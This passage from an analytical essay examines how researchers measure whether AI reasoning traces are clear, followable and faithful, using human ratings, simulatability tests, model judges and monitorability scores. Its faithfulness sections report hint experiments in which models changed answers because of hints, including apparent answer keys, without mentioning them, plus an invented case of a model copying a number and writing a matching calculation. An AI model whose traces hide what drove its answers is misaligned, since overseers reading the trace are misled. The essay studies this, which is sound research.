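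The comparison between summaries and answers alone doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points and appeal by 0.58, but readers who saw them scored 0.07 problems lower on average. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.37 to +0.23, so summaries can't have helped much. The summary group also took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, though they spent part of the extra time rating the reasoning.

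None of the questions tested whether participants could restate a trace or predict the model's next answer. The study is strong evidence that people can like and trust a format more without solving more problems, but it does not show how well they understood the reasoning they read.

### What the mediation analysis can't prove

Fernandes and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to study why people overestimated their scores. This method separates the part of a format's effect that occurs through changes in another variable, called a mediator, from the rest of the effect. Their mediators were trust and appeal.

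Full traces raised appeal by 0.45 standard deviations compared with answers alone. Among people with the same format and the same level of trust, those who rated appeal one standard deviation higher overestimated their scores by 0.15 standard deviations more. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.067 standard deviations, or about a seventh of one problem. Full traces increased overestimation by 0.70 problems in total, so appeal accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase. Trust had no significant indirect effect once the model included appeal.

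Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people take a pleasant, fluent interaction as a sign of their own competence. The data fit this account but don't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the format but not how appealing people found it, so the link between appeal and people's estimates of their own performance is only a correlation. People who thought they had done well might have rated the AI as more exciting for that reason. This is plausible because they rated its appeal after all ten problems, and apparently after estimating their performance too.

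Appeal is also an odd measure of fluency. The same questionnaire has a scale for practical qualities such as clarity and ease of use, which seems closer to fluency, but the analysis doesn't use it. For summaries, the paper describes an effect "fully mediated" by appeal, although summaries had no significant effect on overestimation.

### Do ratings predict who can predict the model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability directly. Their models were small classifiers that predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five methods explained the classifiers' predictions, for instance by listing the words that most influenced each one. These explanations aren't reasoning traces, but the tests would work for traces too.

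In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, the classifier's decision and an altered version of the case, and predicted the decision on the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one. Any improvement should come from the explanations, although practice and chance can also change scores. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the right answer themselves.

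Students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points for film reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 for incomes.

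Those intervals are wide enough to include a useful relationship. If accuracy were 5 points higher for each scale point, it would be about 20 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 2. Most of the methods also didn't clearly improve predictions, so there was little benefit for the ratings to predict. Of 20 tests for improvement, two were significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about one.

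The methods' average ratings only partly matched their average gains in accuracy. On the income data, LIME, which lists the features that pushed a decision one way or the other, had both the highest rating and the largest gain in accuracy (11 points). A combination of four methods had the second-highest rating and the smallest gain (0.3 points).

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in their later study of rescue agents, described earlier. Participants liked two kinds of explanation about equally but predicted the agents' moves far better with one of them.

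### Felt understanding and actual decisions

Most readers have some goal other than predicting a model's answers. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared prediction with a real decision in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

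In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but trusted and preferred the kind that showed similar meals. In the other experiment, people made their own decisions with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| Measure, when people made their own decisions | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
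| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chose this version as preferred | 37% | 63% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

After each decision, participants rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." These ratings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = 0.51), even though people resisted wrong advice much better when the explanation showed similar meals. Participants preferred and trusted the other kind more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

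The prediction task did no better than the ratings, because it showed no difference in accuracy and reversed the preference. So a simulatability test is useful for testing whether readers can anticipate a model, but it may not show whether they will make better decisions.

Felt understanding was sometimes informative, however. People who saw any explanation reported slightly more understanding than people who saw only the AI's advice (3.84 against 3.67), and they decided correctly more often (74% against 68%).

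A more recent study comes closer to reasoning traces, because its explanations show the steps behind a chatbot's claims about website visits. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) gave participants the claims alone, with computer code, or with citations that displayed each step of the analysis. Participants rated how well they understood the AI's steps on a scale from −3 to +3. In the second of two experiments, four of the ten claims were wrong.

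| Measure, from −3 to +3 | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the steps, experiment 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| Understanding of the steps, experiment 2 | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| Perceived accuracy of wrong claims, experiment 2 | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

In the second experiment, people reported similar understanding whether they saw code or citations, but they were far better at recognizing wrong claims when they saw citations. The citations marked errors in red, so this difference doesn't prove deeper understanding. More surprisingly, participants who saw no explanation, and therefore none of the AI's steps, still rated their understanding of those steps well above the midpoint on average. Code readers also felt that they understood, although more than half of them were beginners or had no coding experience. Law and colleagues didn't test comprehension,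 so how much participants actually understood is unknown.

### Adding a short test to a rating study

The simplest addition is one multiple-choice prediction after the confidence item. For the trace above, the question would change the triglycerides to 300 and offer four answers:

- **155** follows the trace.
- **145** uses the correct formula.
- **141** repeats the old answer.
- **205** subtracts only the HDL.

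A reader's wrong choice shows what they misunderstood. The trace should stay on the screen, or the question will partly test memory. A second question can measure readers' calibration by asking how likely their prediction is to be right.

Even a test with three options per question can show that people understand less than they think. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports a survey in which more than 70% of people first said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could identify the accepted definition and explanation.

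Some raters will get the prediction right by guessing or from their own knowledge. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving the same question to a separate group who see the problem and the model's answer but not the trace. If 60% of trace readers and 55% of this group get it right, the trace has helped little, even if its readers feel they understood it.

Testing comprehension can also change the ratings it is meant to check. Raters should score their confidence before they see the question, but after the first question they will expect another, and may read the next trace more carefully or rate themselves more modestly. Buçinca and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding about meals. Most preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task, and the researchers suspect that talking made them engage more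 with the explanations. One solution is to collect all the clarity ratings first, then put the traces back on the screen and test comprehension.

Strict pairs also let a rater who has worked out the changed LDL problem from one trace reuse the method for the next trace about the same patient. Testing only one trace per problem is safer, but it makes the test much less precise than the ratings. If each of Pal and colleagues' 15 raters had read all four traces for five problems, this rule would have produced 75 answers, or about 19 per source. Even if all the answers were independent, two sources would have to differ by about 40 percentage points (45% against 85%, for example) for an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% would take about 350 answers per source. With four sources and five questions per rater, that means around 280 raters.

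A study too small to compare sources can still use the test to check its confidence item. Suppose 15 raters answer five questions each and give a confidence score of 4 or 5 in 60 of the 75 cases. If they predict the model's answer correctly in 50 of those 60, the scores are probably some evidence of understanding. If they are correct in only 20, barely more than the 15 expected from guessing among four options, the researchers should not describe the scores as evidence of understanding.

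## Followability measured by what another model can do with the reasoning

Testing whether people understand a trace can take hundreds of raters, so some researchers use a second language model as the reader. They give it the trace and check whether it reaches the conclusion the trace leads to.

Unlike a rating, this measure records what another model can do with the reasoning, so a trace can't score well just by looking tidy. But the model reading it may already know the LDL formula, can probably read German and Chinese, and doesn't get tired, so a trace that works for the model could be useless to a person.

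Other researchers ask a model to score traces on a scale, as a human rater would. This also takes few resources, but the score is still a judgement about the text and has to be checked against people's judgements.

### Cross-model consistency

Pal and colleagues used five reasoning models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. Their procedure has four steps:

1. One model, or an ensemble, writes a trace for a problem.
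2. OpenAI's o4-mini deletes every sentence that states the answer.
3. Each of the five models answers the problem with this trace in place of its own reasoning.
4. The researchers count how often two models give the same answer, averaged over all ten pairs of models.

On the medical calculations, this consistency rose from 25% to 66%. Models could agree on a wrong answer and still count as consistent. If a trace wrongly divides the triglycerides by 6 and all five models answer 141, the trace's consistency is 100%.

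Many of the matching answers must have been wrong. No kind of trace raised the five models' average accuracy above about 42%, and two models can't agree on right answers more often than they are right on average. So at least 24 of the 66 percentage points were agreement on answers marked wrong. The researchers later repeated the analysis with a corrected answer key and found the same trends in consistency, as expected, because consistency doesn't depend on the key.

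The second step is hard to do cleanly, because a line such as "215 − 10 − 77 = 128" is both a reasoning step and the answer. The smallest model solved 10% of the problems with no trace, 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's full traces and 26% once the filter had removed the answers, so part of the help had come from the answers. With traces from the QwQ+DAPO/OSS ensemble, which the human raters scored highest, its accuracy fell only from 40% to 39% after filtering. That ensemble's steps may have been so complete that a weak model could finish the calculation, or the filter may have missed more of its answers.

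*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) makes the same point about transfer in general. A trace can help a second model by containing the answer, by providing partial reasoning to continue, or by interacting with that model's existing knowledge. A successful transfer doesn't show which of these happened.

Some of the ensembles' advantage in consistency could also come from models reading text they helped write. Pal and colleagues found that two models agree more often when one of them helped write the trace. Four of the ten pairs include a writer when a single model produces the trace, compared with seven for an ensemble, or nine if the evaluator counts as a writer.

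### Do ratings follow consistency more closely than accuracy?

Pal and colleagues conclude from their user study that consistency predicts human preference better than accuracy does. The comparison uses the four trace sources that people rated. The table shows each source's lead in clarity and the average accuracy of the five models when they read its traces without the answers. The last column gives that average recalculated from the five models' separate results, because one printed average doesn't match them.

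| Trace source | Lead in clarity over GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy, as printed | Accuracy, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ+DAPO/OSS | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.396 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.382 |
| QwQ+OSS/DAPO | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.390 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 0.39 | 0.394 |

The four sources differ in accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, or 7 answers out of 500, so comparing them could hardly have revealed even a strong preference for traces that lead to right answers.

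With so little variation, the correlation between accuracy and clarity depends on trivial choices. It is +0.41 with the printed averages, −0.10 with the recalculated ones, and −0.64 with recalculated averages for the full traces, including answers. The figure behind the claim is captioned only as plotting "accuracy", so readers can't tell which version it shows.

Consistency may still be the better predictor, but a fair test would need sources that differ in accuracy. The researchers already had such sources, since traces from their two smallest models led to average accuracies of only 23% and 24% without the answers. Including them in the survey would have shown whether raters rated them lower.

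### Legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to score traces directly for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. The researchers want developers to notice if a new training method makes reasoning harder for people to monitor.

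The prompt includes worked examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. In the four shown here, the question is in English and the model's final answer is 5.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation from the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a switch to "Newton's law of triangles" and a result of 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

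The third example shows an advantage of these scores, which separate two questions that the item "the reasoning steps were clear and well explained" combines. The fourth shows how lenient the scores are. A person would probably object to a trace that abandons the right answer for an invented law, but Emmons and colleagues assess only whether the necessary reasoning is present and readable.

The followability score covers only difficult problems that the model solved, because an easy problem may not require written reasoning and a failed attempt may be muddled for other reasons. The LDL traces that end in 142 or 141 would therefore get no score.

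With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, five models averaged between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage. DeepSeek R1 scored 99.2% for legibility. Participants in the study by Bhambri and colleagues gave R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 for understanding, about 60% of the way up the scale, and found them exhausting. The two results come from different problems and different questions. The legibility score doesn't penalize length or wrong turns, so a trace can get the maximum score and still take a long time to read.

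Emmons and colleagues checked their scorer in two ways. First, they wrote several versions of a solution to a chemistry problem, from excellent to gibberish, and decided what each should score. The scorer eventually gave those scores, but the researchers had used the same cases to improve its prompt, so the match was partly a result of tuning. Second, they damaged real traces by encoding them, scrambling words or deleting paragraphs, and the relevant score fell as expected.

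Neither check used a panel of human raters. The checks show that the scorer can distinguish good text from badly damaged text, but most rating studies compare traces that are all readable. To test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favored its own traces, the researchers repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results. However, both are Google models and could share a bias, so a scorer from another company would have been a better test.

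Coverage also depends on who reads the trace. Emmons and colleagues note that the scoring model's ability affects which steps it lets a trace skip. A strong model might treat "divide the triglycerides by 5" as too obvious to state, but a programmer could not follow the trace without it.

### Checking a model's scores against people's

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared model judges with lawyers on the same traces. Two groups of Korean lawyers judged whether answers to 44 legal problems covered each relevant issue and reached the right conclusion on it. Strong models agreed well with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed much less. The lawyers and models were judging specific questions with fairly definite answers, so the result may not extend to judging whether a trace is clear.

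*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, distinguishes a judge's agreement with people on averages from its agreement on single traces. A judge might rank the models in the same order as people do, because averaging cancels its errors, yet be unreliable about any single trace. Such a judge is good enough for comparing models, but not for a hospital that wants to withhold unclear traces from its doctors.

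Using several judges helps only with errors they don't share. *CLORE* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, has models from three companies estimate how much of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, then averages their estimates. If all three models count dense notation as legible when people can't read it, the average will understate how much of the trace is illegible to people.

### How far a weak model gets with a strong model's trace

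In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test what a weaker model can do with part of a trace. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and law school admission problems (LSAT). For each problem the stronger model had solved, they gave a small model the first three sentences of the trace, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, the small model had to continue from there and answer.

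The score, called transfer utility, is roughly the small model's average accuracy over all these cut-off points. It is high when a short extract is enough to lead the small model to the correct answer. The experiments used about 6.4 million attempts by small models, far more than researchers could ask of people.

More accurate models tended to write less useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility, while QwQ-32B ranked near the top with only 51% accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39.

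The paper gives a 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36 for that correlation. An interval that narrow would require roughly 3,000 independent observations, so the paper presumably treats problems or traces as the sample. For a claim about reasoning models in general, the sample is the 12 models, and the interval would run from about −0.8 to +0.2.

Transfer utility also rose with the length of the trace (correlation +0.68), perhaps partly because of how it is scored. Suppose a trace reaches the answer in its tenth and last sentence, and a small model is right 30% of the time before seeing the answer and always afterwards. The small model is tested after every third sentence and at the end, so it reads extracts of 3, 6, 9 and 10 sentences, and the score is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4, or 0.48. Now add 30 sentences that recheck the result. The answer appears in 11 of the 14 extracts, and the score rises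 to 0.85, though people would probably find the longer trace more tiring and no clearer.

Comparisons with human ratings are mixed. GPT-OSS-20B, which Pal and colleagues' raters scored lowest, was also near the bottom for transfer utility in mathematics. But a later version of DeepSeek R1 came second on all three sets of problems in a published comparison of 11 models, although people had rated R1's traces below summaries, explanations and templates. The two R1 results don't contradict each other, because those ratings didn't compare R1's traces with other models' traces, but they do suggest that small models benefit from detail that people find tiring.

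Roytburg and colleagues also compared transfer utility with the scores of reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlation was close to zero. This is only indirect evidence about human readers, and the researchers leave the study of human readers to future work.

Another experiment tested whether small models can detect errors in the traces. On mathematics, error flags from the small model Phi-3-Mini were more often correct for traces from sources with high transfer utility (correlation +0.90 for planted errors). On the science questions, no such relationship remained after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy there was only 54% to 57%, against 50% for guessing, because checking a scientific fact requires knowing it. Medical calculations require both mathematics and factual knowledge,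 so a weak model, like a lay reader, might catch a bad subtraction but accept a wrong formula.

The model reading a trace can also cause a poor transfer score. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found cases in which a trace stated the correct answer but the model reading it gave a different one.

### Illegible traces and a faulty server

Jose (2025) had GPT-4o grade how illegible traces from 14 models were and reported that several of the models, including DeepSeek R1, often lapsed into nonsense. One R1 trace contained the phrase "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products".

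The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the company running R1 for the experiment had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist used Jose's code to ask R1 the same 100 science questions through a different company.

| Measure | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (lower is better) | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces graded 7 or worse | 20.3% | 0% |
| Answers graded correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |

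The new host's version was also more accurate, which makes it unlikely that the garbled text was R1's normal way of reasoning. Jose replied that the evidence was convincing and that bad setups had contaminated the results. The repeat covers only R1. Jose thought the results for Qwen models depended less on the host, but wasn't confident.

GPT-4o was right that the text was garbled, but attributing this to the model was a mistake. A human rating study could make the same mistake, because the source of a trace is a model together with the settings and server that run it.

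According to Jose, the grader sometimes gave poor grades to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. It marked down one of the new traces partly because the chemical notation might confuse readers who didn't know it, so the grade partly reflected a guess about the audience. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post by another researcher who had trouble reproducing such results in open models, also describes limitations of using models to detect illegible text.

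### Traces that models and people read differently

Invented traces can show where a model is a poor substitute for a human reader. This one mixes German, Spanish and Chinese:

> LDL = Gesamtcholesterin menos HDL, 再减去甘油三酯的五分之一. 215 − 10 − 77.

It gives the correct formula, and most large models could finish the subtraction, so cross-model consistency would be high. Yet few people could explain where the 77 came from. Emmons and colleagues' prompt would catch the problem, but only because it includes a rule about language. It doesn't cover every other way a text can suit models better than people.

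The earlier trace that clearly explains a wrong formula and arrives at 141 would have perfect consistency if the models accepted its reasoning, and lay raters would probably give it high scores for clarity too. A strong correlation between consistency and ratings could therefore arise partly because neither measure detects this kind of error. Consistency depends on how readily the models accept what they read, since a better-informed model might notice the mistake and answer 128, which would lower the trace's score.

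Models may also fill a gap in the same way because they learned the same things:

> Apply the usual formula to the three lipid values. They are already in mg/dL, so no conversion is needed.

A lay reader could not work out what to do from this trace, but models that know the formula would all answer 128. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may fail when models share a bias towards a particular explanation, and at least two of their five reader models, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, are from the Qwen family. It helps to have the same models answer without the trace, because if they already agree on 128, their agreement can't be credited to the trace.

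### What a model reader can replace

A model can do the parts of a rating study that need a lot of reading but little knowledge of people. It can check thousands of traces for gibberish and missing steps, alert a developer when a new version's reasoning is less readable, and help choose which traces people should see. For example, it can screen out a broken server's output, which is useful if 15 raters can read only a few traces each.

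Testing what another model can do with the reasoning can't provide ratings of effort, felt understanding or preference, because those are reports of a person's experience. A model can predict these ratings, but researchers have to collect human ratings to check its predictions. The test also can't show that doctors would be able to use the reasoning, since a model and a doctor may fail at different steps.

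To test whether a model's clarity scores can replace people's, researchers should have the model and people score the same traces, then compare the scores trace by trace. Several people should score each trace, because a model can't be expected to agree with raters much better than they agree with one another.

Comparing only the averages for each source gives a very imprecise correlation. With ten sources, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, while with 200 traces for different problems, a correlation of 0.5 has an interval from about 0.4 to 0.6. The sample should include traces like the three above, because agreement on ordinary English traces doesn't show how the model would score unusual ones.

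## Whether ratings can show that reasoning is faithful

Suppose the note for the patient with swollen feet also included a line from an older report, giving his LDL as 128. A model could calculate the LDL from the three lipid values, or it could copy the 128 and write a calculation to go with it. Either way, the trace might read:

> LDL cholesterol equals total cholesterol, minus HDL cholesterol, minus one fifth of the triglycerides. 215 − 10 − 77 = 128.

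People would probably rate this trace as clear, and another model could easily follow it. But if the model copied the number, the trace isn't faithful, and the model might get the next patient's LDL wrong because that patient's older report is out of date.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpreting a model reliably. Yet 16 of the 42 medical AI papers they surveyed treat it as a way to interpret models.

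### The argument against text-only ratings

The copied 128 suggests a general argument:

1. Raters see only the text of a trace.
2. The same text can accompany different computations.
3. A rating of the text alone therefore can't tell those computations apart.

Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. They say human judgement measures plausibility, so researchers should keep it out of tests of faithfulness. If they are right, the "faithfulness" items in the study by Bhambri and colleagues could not have measured faithfulness under any wording.

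Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from better decisions. In their invented example, a system explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. By the same logic, a format that helps readers catch errors isn't necessarily faithful.

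The argument is sound when two computations produce exactly the same trace. But most traces differ, and some differences are informative. In the earlier example, the LDL works out to 128 but the final answer is 205. A careful rater can tell that 205 didn't come from the last subtraction, so the trace is at best an incomplete account of the answer.

Language models, at least, do not detect such breaks reliably. In *C2-Faith* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the steps that researchers had corrupted, but also 29.6% of the correct ones. The check can also show only that a trace is unfaithful, not that it is faithful, because an unfaithful trace can still be consistent.

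Clear traces might also be faithful more often than unclear ones. Suppose half of all traces are faithful, and raters give high scores to 80% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones. A high score then raises the probability that a trace is faithful from 50% to 57%. But researchers can't estimate these percentages without measuring faithfulness by some means other than ratings.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the text of a reasoning trace gives some clues about whether it is faithful. They had GPT-4o-mini read 1,303 traces and score each for unfaithfulness, then compared the scores with human annotators' labels. When one trace labelled faithful was paired with one labelled unfaithful, the unfaithful one had the higher score 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 83% among traces with right answers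 and 68% among those with wrong answers. But if the annotators also relied on the text, this agreement may only show that people and models rate the same traces as suspicious.

Researchers could instead change the 128 in the older report to 140, run the model again and tell raters that the answer changed to 140. Raters would then know that the model had used the older report, and could check whether the trace mentions it. The evidence of faithfulness would come mainly from the intervention, and raters would compare its result with the trace.

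### Hints that models use but don't mention

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints that change their answers. They used six kinds of hint, such as metadata that seems to contain the answer key. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers couldn't take a long, detailed trace as a sign that nothing was missing.

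*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young used two automatic methods to decide whether the trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

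| Model | Acknowledged hint, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged hint, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

R1's rate is almost twice the one Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser judge or changes to the hosted model could explain the difference. The two methods also gave very different rates, 53.9% and 97.3%, when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, perhaps because a trace can mention the professor without relying on the opinion. So the rates are uncertain, but by either method these models often left out something that had changed their answers.

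Such a trace can look flawless and give a rater no reason to mark it down. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, a small Llama model got an algebra problem wrong. When given a hint pointing to the right answer, it wrote a coherent derivation of that answer and never mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text has to omit much of what a model computes. They also show that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning. In that case the written steps do contribute to the answer, even though a reader can't tell why the model chose them.

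Another part of their evidence is weaker. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who read just one of those traces would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

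### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can recognize how a model uses its own trace. They first needed to know which sentences depended on which earlier ones:

1. DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3-32B solved a school arithmetic problem, always choosing the most probable next token.
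2. The researchers picked a target sentence in the trace and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again from the shortened trace.
4. Another language model scored how similar the new sentence was to the original, on a scale up to 10.

A score of 2 or less meant the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more meant it didn't. The researchers discarded cases with scores in between. They checked 200 of the similarity judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

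Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, based on 30 traces for 15 problems. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the marked sentence whose deletion would change the target, and they were shown how the changed target would begin. The best performers earned a bonus.

| Measure | Correct |
|---|---|
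| Guessing | 25% |
| Participants, on average | 29.0% |
| Most popular choice, 25 questions with at least 50% agreement | 40% |
| Participants on Qwen3 traces | 20.9% |
| Participants on DeepSeek R1 traces | 37.8% |

Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. People who expected to do well did no better than the rest (correlation −0.09), so confidence ratings would not have helped identify the readers who understood how the model used its trace.

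With 80 participants, the 4-point lead over guessing is about four standard errors, but the 50 questions are a sample too. If the share of correct answers varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 20/√50, or 2.8 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

Agreement between participants didn't make their answers reliable either. The popular choice was right on 10 of the 25 high-agreement questions, and random choices would do at least that well about 7% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42% instead of 40%, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

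Levy and colleagues compared the two models with a signed-rank test on participants' scores and a mixed-effects logistic regression, and both gave p < 0.001. The regression had a random effect for participants but none for questions. Both tests therefore show that other people would probably do better on these R1 questions, but not that R1's traces are easier to interpret in general. If we assume the same 20-point standard deviation between questions, the gap is about three standard errors, so it may well be real but is less certain than the p-values suggest.

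The participants didn't rate clarity, so the study is only indirect evidence about clarity scores. But they couldn't pick out the influential sentence even when asked to choose it from four options, so a general score for clear steps is unlikely to reflect which sentence was influential.

### A question about James's sprints

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose between these earlier sentences:

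- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence restating how often James sprints and that each sprint is 60 m
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without that sentence, the model begins, "So first, maybe I should find". B seems the obvious choice because it contains the 60 meters, but the problem also states that fact, so the model can still write the target sentence when B is deleted.

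A participant who chose B may have understood the arithmetic. Their mistake was about which deletion would change how the model continued, and that depended on a stock phrase with no information about James.

Another question is harder still. R1 has calculated that 16 glasses cost $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced it is the first one, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted that sentence, R1 went straight on to state the total. The most popular choice was the calculation of the discounted price, a sensible guess about what R1 might be checking.

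### Is deletion a fair measure?

These examples show that the test measures a real effect, but only on the next sentence and not on the answer. In the glasses question, the model may reach $64 with or without the phrase, and someone checking the bill wouldn't care which words prompted the model to look again.

Deletion can also miss necessary information that appears twice. If a trace gives a fifth of the triglycerides as 77 in two places, deleting either one leaves the other, so the test counts both as unnecessary, even though the model may have needed one of them. A fairer test would delete both, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the trace.

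Always choosing the most probable token can exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. Suppose two continuations have probabilities of 41% and 40%. Deleting part of the trace may shift each by only one point, but that can reverse their order and produce a completely different sentence. A deletion that cuts the leading continuation from 95% to 55% leaves the output unchanged. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this problem by measuring how the parts of a trace affect the probability of later text.

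The test never offered the sentence just before the target as an option, because a model tends to write its last sentence again if that sentence is removed. Readers might have done better with that option, since a sentence often follows from the one before it.

Removing steps can even contradict human judgement. Angdembay and colleagues used a benchmark that includes a score for how much a model's answer changes when steps are removed. A higher score should mean a more faithful trace, but traces that annotators had labelled unfaithful scored higher on average. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, while one that is justifying a given answer may depend on the exact text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that researchers can't observe faithfulness directly,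 and that their substitutes for it rest on different assumptions.

### How much a step changes the likely answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance without deleting anything. They stop a trace just before a step and have the model finish it 50 times, then do the same just after the step. Each time, they count how often the model reaches the answer it originally gave. The difference estimates the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for a change in expected reward:

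advantage = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

The reward here is 1 if the model reaches the original answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers can also reward only correct answers, to measure how much a step helps the model solve the problem correctly.

Two sentences from one geometry trace show why reading may not be enough. Both look like routine self-checks. "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the probability, but "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised it from about 52% to 94%.

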